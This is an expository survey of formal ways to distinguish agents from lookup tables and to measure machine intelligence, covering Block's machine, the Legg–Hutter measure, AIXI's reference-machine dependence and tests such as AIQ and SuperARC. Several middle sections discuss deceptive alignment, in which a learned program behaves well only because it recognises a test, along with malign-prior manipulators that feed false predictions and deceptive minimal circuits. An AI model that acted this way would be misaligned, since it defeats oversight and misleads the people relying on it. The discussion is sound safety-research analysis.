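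Alfred Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, worked out how many correct answers it takes to exclude a table. He allows the table to store its inputs and outputs in the most efficient code. If it has m cells and the i-th distinct word fills $n_i$ of them, the best code gives that word $\log_2(m/n_i)$ bits, and the table takes at least

$$L_{\min}=\sum_i n_i \log_2\frac{m}{n_i}$$

bits. Suppose a black box contains a program of a million bits, and seems to copy its input and add a thousand zeros. If all inputs and outputs differ, a table of a million bits has room for about 63,000 words, or 31,500 pairs. Once the box has answered more inputs than that correctly, it cannot contain such a table.

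This depends on Harwood's definition of a table, which must store every input as well as every output. A plain list can leave out the inputs, so that the 617th bit is the answer to question 617. For 31,500 yes-or-no questions, the list takes 31,500 bits, whereas Harwood's formula gives about 565,000. A commenter pointed out that a program could also reduce the input to a smaller number and then look that up. Harwood agreed that only the number of different outputs can rule out every use of a table, but he did not mind such hybrids much. In his view, a program that squares the last digit of a number by finding that digit and consulting a ten-row table has captured something real about the function.

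Another commenter doubted that the distinction matters, because computing a function is a very good way to compress its table. Harwood replied that the two differ on inputs missing from the table, which must exist whenever there are more possible inputs than bits in the program. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) similarly argues that a system that uses a table can at best interpolate naively when it meets an unfamiliar input or a new kind of goal. The paper concludes that a system needs a world model to choose well across a wide range of circumstances. That conclusion is too strong if tables are the only alternative the paper rules out.

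### Block's machine and the compressed Turing test

A machine passes Alan Turing's test if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would pass without thinking, by using a lookup table. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into a fixed time, such as an hour. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. After each further message from the judge, it finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and again prints the next line.

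Block judged that this machine has no more intelligence than a toaster, although it converses as well as its programmers do. He concluded that intelligence depends on the processing that produces the behaviour, a view he called psychologism. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the evidence for this is its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The reply has some force for a machine limited to an hour, since a longer conversation would exhaust its store. But the judge in the original test has only an hour, and Block can make the machine's answers as good as he likes for that long.

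Nobody could build Block's machine. English text carries very roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about $2^{100}$ sensible remarks of 100 characters. If the judge makes ten of them, the machine must store replies for around $2^{1000}$ histories, or about $10^{301}$, while the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block knew the store would be too large to build, but he needed the machine only to be logically possible to show that the concept of intelligence involves more than behaviour.

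However, someone who wants to recognise intelligence in practice can identify the machine by the size of its store. In *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, Dowe and Hajek (1997) proposed requiring a candidate to pass the Turing Test and also possess a compressed representation of the subject it talks about. They called a later version of the proposal "non-behavioural" because a judge cannot check the extra requirement through conversation. Matthew Mahoney's *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) replaces the conversation with a measurement of the compression ratio on a standard body of text.

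Dowe and Hájek's requirement works well against Block's lookup table. The length limit can be very generous, because a program a billion times larger than all the digital storage on Earth would still be far too small to hold the table. The limit applies to the program as supplied, so nobody has to find the shortest one. But passing shows only that a candidate has found regularities in conversation, not that it models or wants anything.

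### Short programs that are not agents

Altair's own example of a short program that passes the test without being an agent is the rule of keeping one hand on the left wall of a maze. In a maze without loops, all the walls are connected, so a walker who follows them passes through every corridor and must reach the exit. The rule needs no map or plan and hardly any memory. In a maze with loops, the walker may circle a free-standing block of wall forever. Any length limit that allows an agent will also allow this rule, because the rule is far shorter.

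IQ tests have a similar weakness. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) described a fairly small program that regularly scored close to the human average of 100. They suggested that these tests are easy to automate because giving one takes little more than a list of questions with known answers, whereas the judge in a Turing test can follow up on earlier replies. Altair therefore wants a diverse class of environments. In his filter, this diversity matters more than the length limit, which removes long programs but not a short rule that happens to suit the test.

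Tables also pass both the performance test and the length limit if there are few tests. The answers to twenty yes-or-no questions fit in a list of 20 bits, which is shorter than any agent. Harwood likewise notes that a table may be shorter than a program for the function if a box has to answer only a few inputs. The number of tests therefore has to grow with the length of the program, as the bound for independent tests requires. A program may also pass by exploiting a mistake in the test, such as a scorer that accepts a blank answer.

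Many programs fall between a table and a planner. The post with the addition example separates reflex programs, which react only to the present observation, from programs that keep an internal record of the world. A pure reflex program fails when asked to repeat the previous number, because it has no memory. Richer tasks are less clear. A program that wins at the racing game Mario Kart may be tracking its rivals and planning, or it may just have good reflexes. In another task, one button raises a number and another lowers it, and which is which changes from trial to trial. A program that always brings the number to the same value has to find out which button does what and remember it. After that, it needs only a reflex and that one bit of memory, which is a model of the world in a very thin sense.

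A more basic difficulty is that a real planner may have no separate parts to find. Alex Flint, in a comment on Wentworth's post, described a program that starts with some plan and repeatedly improves it. In each round it samples many possible models of the world and adjusts the plan a little for each one, in proportion to how well that model fits the observations. It should eventually arrive at the same plan as a program that first picks a best model and then plans. Yet its memory never holds a model that represents its overall beliefs.

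Flint's program takes more computing time than one with separate parts, but it need not be longer, so a length limit gives no reason to expect separate parts. Flint thought it would be very interesting if the fastest version had to have them, and his example of a computer that deploys robots makes this fairly plausible. The computer can copy each day's most successful robots with small changes, but then it is hard to find a model anywhere. It can also train a predictor of how a robot design will perform and search for designs with high predicted performance. This second method has an obvious model and search, and engineers would adopt it because it is faster. If the fastest version does need separate parts, a limit on running time might select for Wentworth's structure better than a limit on length.

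### What good performance proves

In 2025 and 2026, several groups proved theorems that derive a model of the world from an agent's performance, without any limit on length. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with finitely many states, in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The agent receives goals of up to d steps, and its probability of achieving each one is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy.

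Their proof extracts the probabilities by offering the agent a choice. Say we want to know how often a certain action opens a certain door. We give the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways: press the left button first and then have the door open at most k times in a fixed number of attempts, or press the right button first and have it open more than k times. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier outcome. If we repeat this for each k and note where the agent switches from right to left, we can read off roughly how often the door opens. For a true probability P, the error is at most

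$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(d-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the door opens half the time and the agent's failure rate δ is 10%, goals of 101 steps determine P to within about 7.5 percentage points, and goals of 10,001 steps determine it to within 0.75 points. Richens and colleagues prove that no such method can work for agents that only aim at the next step, because these agents can be optimal without their choices revealing the probabilities.

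A lookup table that stored the right button for every goal would also satisfy this theorem, and we could read the same probabilities out of it. The theorem shows that a competent policy carries the information in a model, but not that anything inside the program looks like a model. Under Wentworth's rules, this result does not count. It also leaves out values, one of Altair's three parts, because the goal comes from outside and the agent need not represent any values of its own.

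Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes somewhat closer to describing an agent's internal workings. His theorems require good performance only on average and allow the agent to act at random or to see only part of the environment. One theorem concerns memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the right bet about what comes next is "yes" after one and "no" after the other, each with at least 90% confidence. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both, it bets the same way and must do badly in one of them. An agent that confuses such pairs in a tenth of its tests loses, on average, at least 4.4% of the success it could have had. An agent with low losses must therefore distinguish these histories in its memory.

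They do so only for distinctions that the tests involve. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from the related fact that general agents perform better on some goals than on others, so it certifies an agent's model one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone.

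A single goal can be enough to measure how much a policy reveals about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves that an observer who knows nothing about an environment with $s$ states and $a$ actions gains exactly $s\log_2 a$ bits by learning which fixed policy earns the most reward there. There are $a^s$ policies that assign one action to each state, and each is the best one in an equal share of all environments, because swapping actions in the right states turns an environment that suits one policy into one that suits another. With 1,000 states and four actions, the observer gains 2,000 bits.

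A table with one action per state also takes 2,000 bits. Since all the policies are equally likely to be the best, the counting argument for random strings shows that fewer than one in a thousand of them has a program more than 10 bits shorter. In an environment drawn at random in this way, the table is therefore nearly the shortest optimal policy of this kind, and a length limit that removed it would almost always remove all the others. A length limit favours planners over tables only if the environment has regularities that a planner can use. Wentworth expects real environments to have them, because physical laws are the same everywhere and influences travel at a limited speed.

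The theorem covers only policies without memory. A short program with memory could explore an unknown environment, learn which actions earn reward, and do almost as well in the long run. It would also do so in the next environment, where the stored table would be useless. Testing each policy in a whole class of environments, as Altair insists, therefore gives learning an advantage, and the length limit stops a program from storing a separate table for each environment.

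### Agents with other goals

A short program might also pass the test because it contains an agent with some goal other than doing well on the test. The simplest reason is that stating a goal and a way to search for actions can take fewer bits than listing the right actions for many situations. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) therefore expected a preference for simple policies to favour mesa-optimisers, their term for learned programs that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective.

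The argument holds only if the task is varied enough to justify the extra length of a search procedure. This can fail, as the wall-following rule shows, and a searching program also has to include a model or a way to learn one. There must also be a wrong goal that passes the test and takes no more length to specify than the right one. If every exit in the test mazes has a red door, "go to the red door" and "go to the exit" both pass, and the shorter one has the advantage. A tester can rule out the red-door goal by adding mazes where red doors lead nowhere. This doesn't work if the program recognizes that it is being tested and behaves well to pass, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Such a program could have almost any long-term goal, including a very short one.

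*What does the universal prior actually look like?* (Paul Christiano, 2016) described a stranger route, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) set it out at length. Some programs in Solomonoff's mixture simulate whole universes and print whatever appears at a certain place in them. If intelligent beings evolve in one of these universes, they might take control of that place and use it to influence anyone who makes decisions with the universal prior. They would print correct predictions until they had gained trust, then print a false one when it mattered.

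For this to happen, some very short program must produce intelligent life. Simple rules can have complicated results. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours, has rules that fit in two sentences, and it can carry out any computation. But nobody has seen life evolve in such a system, and nobody knows how many bits a program needs to produce a universe with life in it. The universal prior at least sets no limit on how long the program may run.

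The inhabitants must also want to interfere. This is perhaps the hardest premise to believe, since they would be using resources to influence a world they can never visit. But interference does not have to be common. If only one in a thousand such universes attempted it, their total weight would fall by a factor of a thousand, which is equivalent to making the programs about 10 bits longer. The inhabitants also cannot know which place in their universe the program reads from. If they control one in a thousand of the likely places, the weight falls by another factor of a thousand, equivalent to about 10 more bits.

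Next, they have to predict the data correctly, because one early mistake rules their program out. To do this, they only have to guess the laws of the user's universe and calculate what the user's instruments will show. Critics object that beings in a computable universe cannot work out what someone with the uncomputable universal prior will do. That limits how well they can time the false prediction, but it doesn't stop them from matching the data.

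The last premise, that the manipulators outweigh the honest program, is the most doubtful. Suppose the honest program simulates our physics and then points to the camera whose pictures we want to predict. Singling out one atom among $10^{80}$ takes about 266 bits. The manipulators also have to pick out our physics, because they must divide their effort among all the universes they might influence. But within our universe, they need to consider only the places where someone uses the prior for an important decision. If there are a million such places, choosing one takes about 20 bits instead of 266. The manipulators then outweigh the honest program if the laws of their own universe, the rule for reading the output, and the losses for motive and guesswork add up to less than about 246 bits.

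The honest program could use the same shortcut and look for "the place where someone uses the universal prior", but that phrase might take thousands of bits to write as code. The manipulators' program doesn't have to encode the concept, because they evolved and thought of it themselves. Charlie Steiner (2022), in *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.*, at first thought there were too few simple worlds to manipulate all the complicated ones. Rough estimates of the program lengths changed his mind, although he allowed that some clever description of physics from an observer's point of view might favor the honest program after all. All such estimates depend on the reference machine and on complexities that no one can compute, so I would not put much trust in either result.

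Wentworth, in a review of Xu's post, objected that Solomonoff's error bound still holds, whatever these numbers are. If the honest program has 700 bits and is always right, the mixture can make at most 700 mistakes, and with enough data the manipulators lose their weight. This is a good answer for someone who makes many small decisions, but it is much less reassuring for someone with one irreversible decision, since the mixture may make one of its mistakes there.

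A penalty for running time has less effect than one might expect. Under the speed prior, a universe that takes $10^{120}$ steps to simulate loses only about 400 bits, and a program that predicts the data by simulating our whole universe loses a similar amount. The prior gives the most weight to programs that predict the data by some shortcut. Any search that people could run has a far stricter time limit and cannot reach a simulated universe, so the only agents it could find are those that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

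In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018), Christiano considered how far a strict penalty on computation would help against daemons, his term for parts that pursue goals of their own. A circuit is a network of simple logical operations that each run once, so its size measures the total computation. Suppose the smallest circuit for some task contained a daemon that solves the task only because this serves its real goal. The daemon would have to work out that it should solve the task, and then solve it. Removing the first step would leave a smaller circuit that does the same job, which contradicts the assumption that the original circuit was the smallest.

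The argument's weak point is that the two kinds of reasoning may share machinery, so that removing one would damage the other. Hubinger replied in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit could be deceptive for some tasks, in particular if the task itself requires a search for a good policy. The circuit then has to run its own search, and the policy it finds may again be an agent with the wrong goal. Hubinger's argument assumes that such searches do find deceptive agents, so it moves the problem to the circuit's own search without showing how often the problem arises.

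## Scoring agents across all environments, and the choice of reference machine

Wall-followers and agents that look up stored answers can pass a test with only a few kinds of environment, and somebody has to decide which kinds to include. The test's designer can avoid that decision by including every environment that a program can produce. An agent then gets a score averaged over all of them instead of a pass or a fail.

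### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. The result was "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they turned into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for that environment. The weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ sum to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

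An environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits. The weights have to decline somehow because there are infinitely many environments, but this weighting also gives higher scores to agents with a skill that Legg and Hutter find in Raven's progressive matrices. In that IQ test, the candidate sees a few shapes and picks the next one, and the right answer follows from the simplest pattern that fits. Similarly, an agent that has seen only a few rounds of an environment will do best on average if it favors the short programs that could have produced them.

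The measure favors simple tasks but doesn't penalize complex agents, so an enormous lookup table can score almost as well as any agent. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this for a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rounds after round 44 carry less than 1% of the total weight, so a table of AIXI's first 44 moves scores within 0.01 of AIXI. If each round has two possible results, the table has about 18 trillion entries.

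AIXI has the highest possible score because the score is the expected reward that AIXI maximises. This holds only if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine.

### How a change of machine reverses a ranking

Suppose there are three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the others, so it scores 0.25. A second agent earns nothing in the first environment and the full reward in the other two, so it scores 1/8 + 1/32, or about 0.16. The specialist is therefore more intelligent by this measure.

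On another machine, the shortest programs for the same three environments have 5, 3 and 2 bits. The specialist now scores 1/32, or about 0.03, and the second agent scores 1/8 + 1/4 = 0.375. Their ranking has reversed, although both agents behave as before.

The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity against such examples is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

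$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

As with Lisp and Python, c need be no larger than the length of an interpreter. In the example, the complexities shift by at most 3 bits.

This is enough for long-run prediction. If a program of K bits generates a sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of K, and changing the machine adds at most the same multiple of c. An extra 1,000 mistakes would be 0.1% of a million predictions and 0.0001% of a billion. The machine's bias fades because each mistake reduces the weight of the programs that made it.

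The tester fixes the weights in the intelligence measure in advance, and they stay the same however many rounds the agent plays. A shift of c bits in program length can multiply a weight by $2^c$. If one environment's shortest program gets c bits shorter and another's gets c bits longer, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of $2^{2c}$. In the example, the ratio between the first and third environments goes from 8:1 to 1:8, a factor of 64. With an interpreter of 1,000 bits, the theorem puts practically no limit on how two agents may compare if each is better than the other in some environment.

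### Bad universal priors

Leike and Hutter also studied how a badly chosen reference machine affects AIXI. One of their constructions, the dogmatic prior, can be built around any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It adds one environment to an ordinary universal prior and gives that environment nearly all the weight. As long as the agent follows the policy, the environment behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts. After the first deviation, it gives zero reward forever.

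An AIXI with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from doing so. For ε = 0.01, the added environment holds about 99% of the agent's belief. The expected reward for deviating is then less than 0.01, even if it would be the full 1 under the ordinary prior. The agent never finds out that the threat is empty, because the added environment and the ordinary prior predict the same observations until it deviates.

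Suppose an agent is rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI will then get a third of the bits right indefinitely, while guessing by coin toss would get half right. AIXI still correctly predicts the results of its own actions. An agent that cares only about the present round would avoid the problem in this task, because no threat about the future could affect its choices.

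Their indifference prior applies to an agent that ignores rewards after some round m. Every program on the machine starts with m extra bits, which scramble the agent's first m actions before they reach the environment. On average over these bits, the agent's actions don't affect what happens, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which prevents AIXItl, the computable variant of AIXI, from taking any action.

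Changing the reference machine can change the scores just as easily. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built for one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. They also prove that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable choice of machine.

A small variant of their construction shows that a slight change of reference machine can give AIXI a very low score. Suppose that AIXI with reference machine U starts by going left. Let U′ be a machine on which the one-bit program 1 produces an environment that gives a total reward of 1 to an agent that starts by going right and 0 to one that starts by going left. All other programs on U′ are programs for U with seven 0s in front, so the old environments now have a combined weight of at most 1/128. AIXI therefore scores less than 0.01, while an agent that goes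 right once and then does nothing scores at least 0.5. Programs for U need only seven extra bits to run on U′, and a program that imitates U′ on U would also be short.

Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, so this guarantee does not distinguish AIXI. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Given a policy and a rival, some environment leads both to the first point where they differ, then gives reward forever after the policy's choice and none after the rival's. The rival does worse there, so it cannot be at least as good everywhere.

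In "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality", Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine. This is a considerable concession, since Hutter invented AIXI.

### Attempts to repair the measure

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and in 2010 Markus Müller tried to rule out such machines without favouring any machine in advance. In effect, he considered a random walk from machine to machine, with a step more likely when one needs only a short compiler to simulate the other. The machines visited most often in the long run would count as natural, but he found that the walk has no stable distribution, so this method does not single out any machines as natural.

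A simpler proposal is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can simulate each other with short compilers. This excludes the indifference prior for agents with a distant horizon, because its machine needs m extra bits to run an ordinary program. It is much less effective against the dogmatic prior. By Leike and Hutter's figures, that prior's machine needs only about seven extra bits when ε = 0.01, and the compiler in the other direction can be short if the enforced policy is as simple as doing nothing. The proposal also leaves the original problem of choosing a standard machine.

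Bill Hibbard suggested leaving out all environments below some minimum complexity L. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, agree that this reduces the dependence on the machine but see no clear way to choose L. A test without simple environments also cannot grade weak agents, and complex environments take many more rounds to give a reliable result. A minimum would not stop deliberate rigging either, because someone could design a machine that gives a chosen environment a program of L + 1 bits and makes every other program much longer.

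A more drastic repair replaces universal machines with finite-state models, in which the environment is always in one of a fixed number of states. With three states and two actions, there are only $3^6$ = 729 ways to assign where each action leads from each state, so a tester can list them all and weight them equally, and everything becomes computable. However, the number of states and the placement of rewards are still arbitrary, and equal weights remove the preference for simple environments that was the point of the measure. If the tester keeps unequal weights, dogmatic priors return. Leike and Hutter name one exception, the class of environments in which the agent can always get back to every state, provided that it looks further and further ahead. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider that class too narrow, since in many real situations an agent cannot undo a mistake.

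One can also repair the agent. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one environment at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. An agent that explores in a way like this can discover that a threat is empty. One exploring variant of AIXI earns average rewards that approach the best still achievable in any computable environment, whatever the machine. But it has to take actions that it believes are very probably disastrous. This standard is also weak, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap where nothing good is possible any more. Better exploration also doesn't make the scores any less dependent on the machine.

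Legg and Hutter suggested that agents should practise on sample environments before the test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, expect AIXI to then score highly on any reference machine, since it can learn which environments the machine weights most heavily. They say the choice of machine still matters for more limited agents.

### The anytime test

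Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because K is uncomputable and the sum has infinitely many terms. Practical tests use a finite sample of tasks and a limited number of rounds.

José Hernández-Orallo had already used complexity theory to build a test in the late 1990s. In his C-test, test-takers give the next letter in a series. An easy item is a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which interleaves two series and continues with g. People's results correlated strongly with their IQ scores. But the C-test involves no actions, so it cannot measure exploration or planning. Small programs had also done well on similar questions in IQ tests.

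The anytime test, which he designed with David Dowe, uses interactive environments. They did not want to sample these directly with the Legg–Hutter weights, because almost all the sampled environments would be trivial. They estimated that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of up to 4 bits carry about 95% of the weight, so an agent could get a high score without handling anything difficult.

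They therefore put several conditions on the environments. The complexity of an environment includes the logarithm of its longest response time, which makes it computable and keeps the agent from waiting for hours. At every point, the agent's actions must still be able to affect its rewards within a set number of rounds. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must get 0 on average. In one of their examples, a robot has three buttons, with a white ball above one and a black ball above another. Pressing the button under the white ball earns 1, and pressing the one under the black ball earns −1. The balls move so that always pressing the first button earns 0.5 per round on average, and always pressing either of the others loses 0.25. Pressing at random earns 0 on average, and a robot that looks for the white ball earns 1 each time.

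If the score is the average reward so far, a candidate can act quickly at random until the average happens to be positive, and then stop. To prevent this, the test counts fewer of the rewards the longer the candidate has been idle. If an agent plays ten rounds in the first six seconds of a one-minute session and then stops, only its first reward counts at the end. If the session ran any longer, none would count.

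The test starts with very simple environments and very short sessions, then adapts the difficulty and the time to the candidate. A tester can stop it at any point and still get an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) tried out a simplified prototype without most of the adaptive machinery. The environments had three to nine cells, and two characters called Good and Evil moved through them in a repeating pattern. The candidate gained reward by meeting Good and lost it by meeting Evil. The main candidate was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how valuable each action has been in each situation.

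Q-learning's results were what a reasonable test should produce for such an algorithm. In 300 random environments with 10,000 rounds each, it learned the patterns and eventually overtook a simple rule that follows Good around. It learned more slowly in larger spaces and scored lower in environments with longer compressed descriptions. When Insa Cabrera put other candidates into the same space, Q-learning did worse because its table had to distinguish more situations, even though the other candidates had no effect on its rewards.

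The comparison with people was less encouraging, since according to Legg and Veness, people did no better than Q-learning. Each person played seven environments for a total of 350 rounds, which took about 20 minutes. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments' random structure suits algorithms better than people. Q-learning also had an unfair advantage, because Insa Cabrera had chosen the best of 400 settings after trying each in 1,000 sessions, while each person took the test once. Still, a test of general intelligence is missing something important if it cannot distinguish a person from an algorithm that relies on a table of past rewards.

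### AIQ

Legg and Veness stay closer to the original formula in their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generate programs at random, symbol by symbol, and use each one as an environment. The agent gets one trial with each program, and its score is its average reward. A program of l bits has probability $2^{-l}$ of being generated, so a plain average already has the right weights. This avoids calculating complexities. For the C-test, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program had taken more than two trillion program runs.

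Their reference machine is BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that writes a random symbol. They discard any program that needs more than 1,000 steps in a round. The first bit of each program determines whether the rewards are negated, so an agent that acts at random scores 0.

They tested a random agent, one that mostly repeats whichever action has paid best, three versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, which approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and sampling possible futures to plan its actions. With 100,000 rounds per environment, scores rose in that order, from the simplest agent to the most advanced. With fewer rounds, MC-AIXI no longer scored highest, apparently because its model takes longer to learn. Giving it more time to plan consistently raised its score, whereas a longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond some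 point.

The ranking hardly changed when Legg and Veness used larger or smaller sets of symbols, or swapped the order of observation and reward. This is modest evidence that the choice of machine matters less in practice than in the worst case. But all these variants are the same language. Legg and Veness expect that a machine like Lisp would favour agents that are good with lists, and one like the logic language Prolog would favour those that are good with logical rules. They also judged the test by whether it ranked the agents as they expected, so it has not yet settled a case in which experts disagree.

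### SuperARC

A team led by Hector Zenil applied the same theory to large language models. King's College London announced the team's test in April 2025 in *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*, and Nature Communications published the study in 2026. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, treats intelligence as the ability to compress data into a short model and use that model to predict.

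For the main ranking, they gave language models 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. They sorted the answers into four groups. Some simply print the sequence, some list the positions of the 1s, some are correct in a more interesting way, and the rest are wrong. The score is

$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100}$$

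where $\rho_1$ is the share of interesting correct answers, $\rho_2$ the share of position lists and $\rho_3$ the share of printed copies. Each δ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger if the formulas of that kind are simpler than the sequences.

The best language model was GPT-4.5, which scored 0.042 and listed positions every time. Several models that only printed the sequences scored about 0.008. The newer GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 got every answer wrong and scored 0.000. The team's method scored a perfect 1.000. It runs a huge number of small programs, records which strings they print, and combines the results for longer strings.

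I would not read this as a ranking of intelligence. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that their own method excels "by design", and they also use it to calculate δ, so one of the methods being compared is also used in the scoring. If a sequence has no shorter description, printing it is the right answer, yet the formula gives that answer at most 0.01. The scores of zero are also hard to interpret. Any of these models can copy a short string, so a model with no correct answers probably tried to find a rule and failed, and the formula ranks it below a model that didn't try to find one. The choice of reference machine also affects complexity most for short strings.

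The models did much better when the test included whole-number sequences. The team attributes this to memorised formulas and left those sequences out of the ranking. This is reasonable, but it also removes the cases in which a model may really have recognised a rule. Scores were stable when the 100 binary sequences were resampled, so the ranking does not depend on a few of them, though resampling cannot reveal a bias in the scoring itself.

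In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil took the lower scores of newer models as a sign that developers optimise for tests based on human abilities. The same article reports that ChatGPT supplied the main idea for solving Erdős Problem 1196, a 60-year-old question about sets of numbers. Zenil responds that such systems are no longer pure language models, because they work with symbolic tools. He also said that the supporters of deep learning had been more right than he used to believe. Developers have since released considerably stronger models than the ones he tested.

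### How researchers use the measure in 2026

The measure is now used mainly to describe a scale on which AI systems can be placed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, describes a continuum of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is one stage. Superintelligence, which the report describes informally as more capable than large organisations of people, comes later, and the theoretical endpoint is "Universal AI", the ideal that AIXI formalises.

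To extrapolate the progress of actual systems, they use trends in computing power and methods that merge the results of many benchmarks. Using the theory and these empirical methods for different purposes seems sensible. The theory gives a precise meaning to the claim that intelligence can go far beyond the human level, without requiring anybody to calculate a score. But each reference machine defines a different AIXI, so the continuum has many possible endpoints, and the theory cannot determine which of two real systems is closer to the end.

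### Capable agents with other goals

A more basic objection would remain even with a perfect reference machine. The measure counts only reward, so it can give a low score to an agent that is very good at achieving something else. A chess program that always tries to lose may need as much foresight as a champion when its opponent is also trying to lose, but a test that rewards wins would rank it last. Leike and Hutter describe the extreme case, a "twin sister" of AIXI that chooses every action to minimise the expected reward. It predicts and plans exactly as well as AIXI but gets the lowest score of all.

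An agent that ignores rewards does not score much better. In AIQ, Legg and Veness run each program twice, once with the signs of the rewards reversed. An agent whose actions don't depend on the rewards behaves the same way both times, so its gains and losses cancel out. However skilfully it pursues its own goals, it gets the same score as an agent that acts at random.

Part of the reply is that the set of environments includes every computable way of assigning rewards, so it contains chess games that reward losing as well as ones that reward winning. The agent must still treat the reward signal as its goal. The measure therefore concerns the ability to take on whatever goal the environment sets, which is useful to know about a system meant to work for others.

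Legg and Hutter also had a practical reason for this choice. Psychologists cannot explain a task to a rat, so they guide it with food, and the same difficulty arises in a general test of machines. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this mixes up two abilities, working out what the task is and solving it, and that the results need careful interpretation. A high score is good evidence of ability, but a low score may mean either that the agent was incapable or that it wanted something else. Reversing the rewards would reveal the ability of AIXI's twin, whose score would jump from the lowest to the highest, but not the ability of an agent that ignores rewards.

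Another option is to score agents by how well they acquire things that help with almost any goal, such as energy, resources and influence. This would identify many capable agents that ignore rewards, but it would give a low score to an agent that efficiently finishes a small job and then switches itself off. Somebody would also have to decide which resources count and for how much.

The most direct solution would be to score each agent by its own goal, but a tester would first need a way to decide which goals a system really has, and whether it has any. Otherwise any policy could get a perfect score, because one can always define the goal as doing exactly what the policy does. A stone, for example, would score perfectly on the goal of lying still.

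## Telling agents from other systems by the simplest description of their behaviour

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting its behaviour. A stone fails this test, because attributing to it the goal of lying still does not help anyone predict what it will do. In what Dennett called the physical stance, an observer predicts a system's behaviour from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, assigns it beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true.

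Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the stances on three examples. Newton's laws predict that a thrown stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, the Go program of 2016, is far simpler to describe by its goal. "It wants to win at Go" takes a few words, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. This network reacts to the board without looking ahead, so the intentional stance can give the simplest description even of a system that does no planning.

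The two descriptions of the thermostat make different predictions if someone rewires it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines connecting its output to an air conditioner. Only the mechanical rule predicts that the thermostat will then switch on the air conditioner whenever the room gets too cold, making it colder still. Levine still finds the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents, since even an operator whose agent books the wrong flight asks what it was trying to do.

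### Devices and agents as rival mixtures

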